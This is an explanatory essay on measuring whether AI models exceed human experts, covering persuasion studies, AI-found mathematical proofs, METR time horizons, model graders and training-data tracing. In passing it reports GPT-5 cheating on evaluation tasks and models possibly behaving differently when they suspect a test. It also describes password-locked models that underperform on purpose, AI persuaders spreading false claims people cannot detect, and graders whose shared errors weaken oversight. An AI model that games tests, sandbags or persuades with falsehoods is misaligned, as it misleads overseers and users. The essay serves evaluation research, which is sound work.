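Deployed systems are far larger than the research models trained on one another's output, and they have had much more training on checked answers. They therefore give a better idea of how far a model can exceed the people it learned from, but they are worse evidence of how it came to exceed them, because developers publish little about how they build these systems.

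The right comparison depends on the kind of ability being claimed. A claim about breadth requires comparing the model's results on many subjects with one person's. A claim about skill requires comparing it with the best people at the task, and a claim about new answers requires comparing it with everyone who has tried the problem.

### Breadth

Few people could do well on a test that covers several sciences at doctoral level. Rein and colleagues published such a test, GPQA, in 2023, with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in a question's subject got 65% right. Similarly qualified people from other subjects could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average, but got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

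One scientist working alone would score about 44% if the three subjects counted equally, averaging 65% in one subject and 34% in each of the other two. Leading models passed 90% before the end of 2025 on the 198-question subset that developers usually report. By then they had also outscored specialists tested in their own subjects, so the score reflects more than breadth.

Research mathematics is a harder test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers span most broad areas of mathematics. According to OpenAI's announcement, a single AI agent produced almost every result from a single prompt (relayed in Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). A mathematician usually spends years learning one of these areas well enough to contribute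 to it.

### Skill at a task that people also do

The most thorough comparison of skill concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

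| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

*Percentage points, relative to the control group. The lead in the last row comes from a slightly different version of the statistical model.*

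The debaters were skilled and well prepared. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best and did an average of eight hours of paid research. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The highest estimate for any of the 275 human persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The AI therefore meets the standard of beating the best person, at least among those tested.

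But the AI's advantage in persuasion came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to a similar length and pace, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and across all groups the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their views. Given an afternoon, a debater could presumably fit 37 claims into a letter, but no debater can produce that many during a live conversation.

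The result therefore doesn't fit skill denoising, in which the model outperforms people by making fewer mistakes. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. But the effects on attitudes had mostly faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

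Models have also outperformed specialists at predicting research findings. In 2024, Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, a test that asks which of two versions of a neuroscience abstract is the original and which has an altered result. The researchers took a model's answer to be the version to which it assigned the higher probability. Models averaged 81% accuracy, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%.

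Speed doesn't explain this result. A neuroscientist can read only a small part of the literature, but a model learns from much of it and may pick up regularities too faint for any one reader to notice. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and found none.

### New answers: the unit distance problem

The clearest cases of answers that no author had given come from mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026).

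Erdős used a square grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, $1 + 64$ and $16 + 49$, so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ turns all these distances into 1. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, so bigger grids do better, but only slowly. For some constant $c$, the number of pairs is about

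$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so in every arrangement. The model found arrangements in which it stays above a fixed positive number.

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), explains that the proof generalizes the grid. A grid point can stand for a number $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Mathematicians know many richer number systems, whose members correspond to points in a space with more dimensions. The model used an endless sequence of these systems, with ever more dimensions, and then flattened each set of points onto the plane while keeping the chosen distances equal to 1.

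The benefit of adding dimensions shows up in the exponent. Suppose that with $f$ dimensions the construction has $n = A^f$ points, and each has on average $B^f$ others at distance 1. The number of pairs is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}A^f B^f = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^{1 + \log B/\log A}$$

If $A$ and $B$ stay the same as $f$ grows, and $B$ is larger than 1, the gain in the exponent never shrinks. In the simplified proof, the gain is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, but any fixed gain, however small, disproves the conjecture. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

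Most of the proof's parts were old. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build the endless sequence of number systems, and others had used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres. A counting argument in the proof resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had published a stronger version of a step that the model worked out in a more complicated way. The proof was new in letting the number of dimensions grow without limit in a problem about a flat plane, and in making the old results work together there.

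This was harder to see than it sounds. Will Sawin, one of the nine, shows that the obvious generalization, which keeps the number system fixed while the grid grows, gives Erdős's own bound whichever system one picks. Nothing in that calculation suggests trying a sequence of systems. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the dimensions, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

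A person might have been able to find the counterexample too. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have succeeded if somebody had assembled them to look for one and they had spent as long looking as they spent studying the model's proof. But she sees no reason anyone would have assembled them, since most people believed Erdős. Thomas Bloom similarly argues that a discoverer had to spend serious time on the problem, doubt the conjecture, persist with unusual number systems and know the relevant theory, and that few mathematicians met all four conditions.

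On this evidence, the proof is an example of skill generalization. The model combined parts from authors who had not been working on the same problem. The ratchet had already produced every major part, including theorems that rested on decades of earlier work.

### Two results that are harder to trace

In July 2026, a second famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, was disproved. Polynomial maps use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, and the conjecture was that any such map that is reversible near every point is reversible as a whole. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables after working with the company's model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

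Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm the counterexample, because it sends $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point. Finding it was harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao counts 1,299 coefficients that must all cancel, far more than a search could get to cancel by luck.

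Mathematicians later explained the map with fairly elementary ideas. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so multiplication sends three different pairs of linear and quadratic polynomials to the same cubic. The difficult part is restricting this multiplication map to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why that works. The explanation came after the discovery, so it doesn't reveal how the model found the map or which earlier work it drew on.

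The strongest evidence that models can do something new is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the results OpenAI released in October. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one fixes the value the other must take. The conjecture implies that when the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some choice of values satisfies 99% of the constraints from games where no choice satisfies more than 1%. No fast method could do this unless a wide range of other hard problems also had fast solutions.

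*What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports that the proof relies on several landmark theorems, including one by Khot, Minzer and Safra that applies without any change. The new part is a gadget, a way of encoding values so that random noise rarely disturbs an honest answer but exposes a dishonest one. In Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, calls the gadget "a completely new bizarre code" unlike the two that specialists normally use. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI.

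People were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Still, nobody has found the gadget in earlier work, so combining known parts doesn't fully account for the AI proof. It may count as what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, though the gadget would have been of little use without the theorem it feeds into.

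Other results in the release look more like the unit distance proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognizes a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two almost unrelated problems. Sauer had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, Hannah Alpert extended that work in a later paper, and the model drew on both. This is a small, easily traced example of the ratchet effect in which a model took the latest step.

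### What training on checked answers adds

Pretraining and later training on checked answers could both have contributed to these proofs. Luo and colleagues found that models did worse on BrainBench after further training for conversation, so that result depends on pretraining. For mathematics, researchers have compared small open models before and after training on checked answers, but they disagree about what the comparison means.

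They usually give both versions many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, the model looks much more capable on a single attempt, although the original could already solve the problem.

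Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their study: the training often raised accuracy on the first attempt but did not widen the range of problems a model could solve with many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. Suppose only an unusual method solves a certain problem, and the original model tries it 1% of the time. The model then has a 92% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. If training on other problems makes the method a hundred times rarer, that chance falls to about 3%.

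We can expect a limit because the training rewards only correct answers that the model itself produces. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training allows it 16, it will almost certainly fail all 16, leaving nothing to reward.

Other researchers reply that training can reach such problems through easier ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes a model more reliable at small tasks it can already manage, until it can chain them into solutions it never produced before. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts. Raising its success rate on each step to 90% would raise its success rate on the whole problem to 59%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* likewise concludes that introducing problems in a planned order can extend what a model can solve.

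Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. For someone using the model, going from one success in 100,000 to 59% is a new ability. But if a model's abilities include every solution it could conceivably produce, it has only become more reliable at something it could already do. The method also overstates the original model's ability when answers are easy to guess. In a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts, whereas it would not produce a long proof.

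Both sides can be right about the models they tested, because the outcome depends on which problems the training includes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models learned to choose between strategies but never developed one they lacked, while the models in *Composition-RL* got better at longer problems after practicing shorter ones. Neither finding shows what happened in a frontier model, whose training may have included far more problems in a carefully chosen order.

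### Search, tools and proof checkers

A finished model can also spend a long time on one problem. Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results each took one to 20 million tokens, roughly three hours of ordinary use at OpenAI's highest subscription level. A swarm of thousands of agents would use far more, but ten million tokens is still about 75 long books of text. Few mathematicians would write that much about a conjecture they expected to be true.

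Timothy Gowers, another of the nine who studied the unit distance proof, suggests a way to think about how much this patience helps. He considers the shortest series of hints that would let an expert find a proof, written as $k$ binary digits. An expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities, so each extra digit doubles the work. A system that can explore 1,000 directions can therefore do without about ten digits of hints. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needed only a short series, beginning with the advice to look for a counterexample.

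At the time, Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample instead of a general proof, because it was easier to imagine a machine finding a counterexample by luck. The October results weaken that reassurance, since Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372. Gowers had also bet that progress would continue, and that AI would soon solve many problems that would not look easy even in hindsight.

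Another system came close to repeating the unit distance discovery without OpenAI's model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes software that ran many agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, for 15 rounds, passing partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The agents arrived at the same central design. The researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, which could have influenced how they set up the run. Even so, the result suggests that much of the ability came from widely available knowledge and organized persistence, and less from anything specific to one company's training.

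A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so people can rely on a result without trusting the model that wrote it. Leech and colleagues report complete Lean certificates for 42% of the October results. A Lean proof must also state its assumptions. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), a Lean version of the unit distance proof runs to 14,831 lines and assumes just two earlier results, both from Golod-Shafarevich theory. The Lean version shows which results the proof depends on logically, but not which papers gave the model the idea.

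### Who or what deserves the credit

People also contributed to all these results. Ramos and colleagues note that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question about the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI staff used another AI tool to improve the explanation of the unit distance argument, which the model had produced in one go. In the persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to rely on information because earlier research had found that this worked best.

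Outsiders lack the access needed to separate the contributions of pretraining and later training. A developer could give the unit distance problem to the pretrained version of the same model, allow it the same number of tokens, and measure how often it succeeded. Even if it failed, the reason would be unclear, because a pretrained model might have learned all the mathematics required but not been trained to reason for that long. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, or the text and problems it trained the model on. It released prompts for only ten of the October results, with shortened summaries of the model's attempts.

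The proofs don't reliably show which earlier work the model drew on. Wood observes that if human authors leave out closely related work, readers assume they had not seen it. A model may have learned from all of it and still fail to cite it. Even with the model's written reasoning on the unit distance problem, Victor Wang, also among the nine, could conclude only that it probably used Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work.

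### Failures that successes can hide

A list of solved problems also doesn't show how often a model fails. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems, so the 372 results amount to about 9%, and some of those solve only a special case. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. When the company published ten earlier solutions that had cost less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

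Wood warns that it will often be easier for a model to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. The persuasion experiments lend some support to this warning. Some of the models made far more false claims than the human persuaders did, while others made fewer. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

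Models can also be confidently wrong about facts that are easy to find on the web. In 2024, OpenAI researchers published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions designed to be difficult for models. Without web access, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and 61% incorrectly, and declined to answer only 1%. Newer models do better, but they still can't recall everything in their training corpora. A specialist would miss most of these questions too, but would usually recognize not knowing the answers and look them up.

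## Auditing from outputs: comparison groups, settings and graders

SimpleQA and the open problems in mathematics give opposite but accurate impressions of what models can do. An auditor who works from outputs has to decide whom to compare the model with, how to run it and how to grade its answers, and any of these decisions can reverse the audit's conclusion.

### A task that needs two fields

Auditors often test a model one subject at a time and compare each score with a specialist's. The imitator from the section on proofs scored 0.84 in each of two fields, while each specialist scored 0.9 in one field and 0.3 in the other. This kind of audit would therefore put the imitator below expert level in both fields.

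But suppose a task requires one correct step in each field, and success at one step doesn't affect success at the other. The model completes the task with probability $0.84 \times 0.84$, or about 0.71. A specialist working alone completes it with probability $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$.

| Fields the task needs | Model | One specialist alone | A specialist for each field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
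| 2 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

*Probability of completing the task if the steps are independent and specialists score 0.3 outside their own field.*

The model could score much lower than this and still beat either specialist on a two-field task. It only needs to score more than about 0.52 in each field, since $0.52^2$ is about 0.27, and a subject-by-subject audit would rate such a model as mediocre.

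The model completes more of the tasks than a specialist whether or not failures in the two fields are independent. It completes 84% if its failures coincide as often as possible and 68% if they never coincide. By the same calculation, a specialist completes between 20% and 30%.

A more serious objection is that combining two steps can itself be difficult. When Balesni and colleagues' models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, they combined an invented fact with a real one in only about three out of ten cases where they could have. At that rate, the model in the example would complete 21% of the tasks, fewer than a specialist. Writing out the reasoning removes much of this difficulty, but auditors can't predict how much. Multiplying subject scores therefore gives only a rough guess, and auditors need to test some combined tasks directly.

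### Whom to compare the model with

The natural way to test whether a model has abilities that no author has is to compare it with the best single person, as the definition of transcendence does. An auditor who compared the model in the example only with the best expert on each question would find it worse in both fields and miss its lead on the combined task.

If the people who might use the model could hire a team, then a team is the right comparison. A government can have a cryptographer and a lawyer work together, and the pair would complete 81% of the two-field tasks. They would no longer outperform the model if misunderstandings between them spoiled more than about 13% of the tasks.

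To judge the risk of misuse, an auditor needs to know what someone could do with the model that they couldn't do with ordinary tools. On the GPQA science test, people with web access scored 34% outside their own subjects, while specialists scored 65% in theirs. If people adopted the answers of a model that scores 90%, a chemist answering biology questions would gain 56 points and a biologist only 25. Comparing a model only with specialists can therefore understate how much it helps people outside the field.

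The baseline of people using ordinary tools changes over time, because those tools now include chatbots. If auditors compare each new model with people using the previous one, every step may look small, even though five successive gains of 20% multiply a person's output by about 2.5. At least one comparison should therefore use a fixed set of older tools.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses people's time as its baseline instead of their scores. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators first estimate how long a human expert takes on each task, then fit a logistic curve to the model's results. For a task that takes an expert time $t$, such a curve gives

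$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $b$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is $h$, the length of task that it completes half the time. Half the time is a loose standard. If $b$ is 1, the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time are only a quarter as long.

A time horizon is only as reliable as the human completion times used to calculate it. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on just five of these and estimated the rest. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, since having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work.

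Even measured task times can be too short, because METR averages only the successful attempts, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). Someone who gives up after ten hours isn't counted. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about four hours to 23. But the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

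Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the systems hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who reads the trend in time horizons as a series of equal steps in ability will misjudge how fast models are improving.

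### What each setting brings out

If a model at temperature one uses a correct but unusual method on 2% of its attempts, 100 attempts will probably include a success. Attempts at a temperature close to zero will not, however many are made. The low temperature is still better for questions on which mistakes are scattered, so an audit needs both settings.

Whether one success in 100 attempts is a useful ability depends on who can recognize the success. Someone trying passwords on a locked file knows at once which one worked, but a patient given 100 different diagnoses doesn't know which one is correct.

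The wording of a prompt can affect whose writing the model imitates. In the two-field example, experts wrote 90% of the text in their own field. The model's score would rise from 0.84 to about 0.89 if an expert-sounding prompt raised the experts' influence on the answer to 99%, and would drop to 0.60 if a beginner-sounding prompt lowered it to 50%. Post-training probably makes finished chatbots less sensitive to wording than the example suggests, since raters prefer competent answers to any question. Auditors can check this by asking the same question in several registers.

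Auditors should also let the model write out its reasoning if its users can let it do so, because requiring immediate answers may hide much of its ability to combine knowledge.

Agents also depend on the software that runs them, which gives them instructions and tools and passes back the results. METR compared its old software, Vivaria, with a newer program, Inspect, on the same tasks.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
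|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

*Time horizon in minutes, rounded.*

Only GPT-4o and o3 did reliably better under Vivaria, and METR suspects that its prompts and tools happened to suit them. But on the larger set of tasks, o3's horizon was about the same under both programs. The choice of tasks mattered more. When METR moved to the new tasks and software together, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and METR attributes most such changes to the tasks and to chance.

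Both programs were competent, but neither was designed to get everything possible out of a model. Extra training can make a larger difference. In one METR experiment, after a small amount of training, models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning 8.8% of the time on average, up from 2.9%, on tasks unlike the ones in training.

Training can also recover a model's hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then acted as auditors who didn't know it. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to restore full performance, and sometimes restored other locked abilities too. Without demonstrations, rewarding successful attempts also often worked.

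If a model can do something only after training on 10,000 worked examples, it is hard to tell whether the examples taught the ability or brought out one the model already had. Auditors can give the same examples to a weaker model as a control. If the weaker model learns nothing from them, the stronger one probably already had the ability. The distinction may not matter to a regulator, because anyone who can retrain the model can produce the ability either way.

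Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

### Grading answers that no single person can check

The embargo question that Abreu and colleagues imagine is hard to answer, and hard to grade, because it requires both a cryptographer and a lawyer. Neither can tell whether the other's half is right. Auditors have several ways around this, but none covers every subject.

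With a proof checker such as Lean, nobody has to follow the proof. A person still has to read the formal statement to make sure it matches the intended problem, but this is usually much easier than reading the proof. Few questions outside mathematics and software have a formal statement, however.

An auditor can also check an output by running the program, building the design or waiting for the event that the model predicted. Outcomes don't depend on anyone's expertise, but they can be slow and noisy. A success rate of 60% clearly differs from coin-tossing only after about 100 yes-or-no predictions. The test itself may also be faulty. When METR revised its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1*, it dropped 15 of the original 170 and updated 53. The reasons included confusing descriptions, scoring mistakes and tasks that a model could easily pass by cheating.

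Consistency checks can expose an error without anybody knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found that a chess program far stronger than any human sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. At least one evaluation in each pair had to be wrong. In the paper's legal example, a model acting as a judge granted bail only after the researchers had added a crime to the defendant's record. Passing such checks doesn't show that a model is right, because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it consistently.

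A team of specialists can divide an answer among themselves. If each specialist notices 90% of the errors in their own field and 30% of the errors in any other, two specialists checking separately would both miss 7% of the errors in either of their fields. But some errors may lie in how the fields fit together, such as a legal term that doesn't mean what the cryptographer assumed. If each specialist notices only 30% of these, both would miss 49%. To catch more of these errors, the specialists would have to work through the answer together, as the nine mathematicians did with the unit distance proof. That is expensive, so an auditor with thousands of outputs to grade can do it for only a few.

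Auditors therefore increasingly use model graders, which are language models that grade another model's answers. They are cheap and can read more than any team of people. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes METR's audit of GPT-5, in which an AI reviewed the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. A grader is useful for this even if it misses some cases, because people can check the ones it finds. It is dangerous, however, to treat a grader's approval as evidence that an answer is correct.

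### Errors that models share

Approval by a second model is strong evidence only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models shared many errors even when different companies had built them.

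An example shows how much correlated errors weaken a grader. Suppose a model and its grader each get 20% of four-option questions wrong, and the grader approves only the answers it would have chosen. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and share a wrong answer on 1.3%, so about 2% of the approved answers are wrong. Now suppose the grader also gets half of the model's missed questions wrong, and picks the same wrong answer as the model in 60% of those cases. They then share a wrong answer on 6% of all questions, and about 8% of the approved answers are wrong.

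Adding more graders helps little if they share the mistake, just as a larger vote can't correct a misconception that most voters hold. Models can share mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text. The copying that makes the ratchet possible can also spread a mistake from page to page, and the mistake can then reach every model, which makes the ratchet's products harder to check.

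*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in model graders, which gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Part of this trend may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. When the official answer to a question is wrong, two excellent models will both be marked wrong for giving the correct one, and these cases make up a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. The studies also relied largely on multiple-choice questions and older models, so their exact figures may not apply to current graders.

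Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, though less directly. The Gemini agents and OpenAI's model agreed on a correct design for the unit distance problem rather than on a mistake, but their agreement suggests that separately developed models can be similar. This similarity also weakens Guo and colleagues' check of their quality filter against a second model family, because two families with the same preferences would give similar results.

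Auditors can reduce the problem by measuring how often the grader approves popular mistakes. To do this, they can include questions that people often get wrong and whose answers the auditors know. They would learn much less from the grader's approval rate on easy questions.

### What METR has been able to establish

METR's recent audits show how these difficulties combine. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but didn't find one. The model solved tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on past trends, some information from Anthropic, and weaknesses that testers had seen, such as a poor choice of what to measure in an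 open-ended research task.

METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 in September and tested it on five tasks, including training a small language model as quickly as possible and evaluating conceptual arguments. A test this short can show that a model has an ability, but it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks one, because a different prompt or a longer search might have revealed it.

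By November, METR had added longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The length of tasks that leading models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), but the times humans need for the new tasks are mostly estimates, and few of the tasks call for judgment. The range of uncertainty was already wide for earlier models, running from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

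Two of the judgment tasks bear directly on auditing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, and METR rated its work "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a reason, separate from any errors the graders share, to be careful with model graders on questions that have no agreed answer.

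Tests with checkable answers can also make a model look more capable than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The gap partly reflects different kinds of task, and the estimates are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements of those models. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

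The most plausible reason is training on checked answers. Researchers at Epoch AI found progress speeding up mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and they caution that other work may not have seen the same speed-up. Auditors can also grade answers most easily in these subjects, so they have their best measurements for the work at which models have improved most and know less about other work.

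Assessments of catastrophic risk can depend heavily on these measurements. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing their own aims was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

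The conclusion about safety therefore rests mainly on the capability estimate. It weakens if auditors have underrated what the models can do, and METR's tests in June had not found an upper limit. The review was also light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

### Whether testing specific dangers is enough

One reply is that auditors don't need a complete account of a model's abilities. A regulator who worries about attacks on computer networks can build a realistic network, cut it off from the internet and see whether the model breaks in. The outcome is easy to check, and the test covers every field the attack requires, so auditors don't have to multiply subject scores. They can also make a clear comparison with human attackers by giving them the same network and the same amount of time.

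The reply is right for dangers of this kind, and an end-to-end test is better than any collection of exams. The test still needs careful elicitation, since one failed attempt under default settings shows little. But auditors can tell when the model has succeeded, so they can sample thousands of attempts without an expert reading each one.

The reply works less well when auditors can't safely run the whole task. They can't test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen by letting it try, so they have to test separate pieces of knowledge and harmless substitutes. That brings back the problem of combined fields. Suppose a task has five stages, each in a different field. A model that scored 0.84 on each stage would complete all five 42% of the time, while a specialist who scored 0.9 in one field and 0.3 in the other four would do so less than 1% of the time. Yet auditors who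 compared the model with a specialist in each field would rate it below expert level all five times.

Other dangers are too broad to reduce to one task. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research, which involves programming, choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to do next. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Even with a threshold set in advance and extensive access to private data, METR's review didn't settle whether the models had crossed it.

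Auditors must also know which dangers to put on the list. They can draw on past attacks, accidents and specialists' warnings, and evidence from the corpus may suggest others. An ability that combines fields nobody has thought of combining is likely to be missing from all of these sources. If a panel of mathematicians had been asked in early 2026 which famous conjectures a model might soon disprove, they would have had little reason to name the unit distance conjecture, because most of them believed it was true.

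## Auditing from the training data: tracing, removing and inferring

An auditor who can't list every ability worth testing could start from the training data instead. If the data contain nothing about a subject, perhaps the model can't do much in it, however it is prompted. Knowing about such a limit would be useful, because auditors who work from outputs can rarely show that an ability is absent.

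Auditors can search the training data for text that matches an output, estimate which documents influenced the output, or compare models trained with and without a subject. Training data are a fair guide to whether a model can correctly state a fact that somebody had to measure or witness, but a poor guide to what it can infer.

### Searching for matching text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, which makes them unusually easy to audit. The data for one of these models contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of this text. The tool's index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A phrase can then be looked up like a word in a dictionary, and repeated halving narrows 4.6 trillion positions to one in about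 42 steps.

The tool finds the longest stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those that are long or contain rare words, and for each one it displays at most ten documents containing it. For responses averaging 458 tokens, the main steps took about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of storage. At that speed, an auditor could check thousands of outputs.

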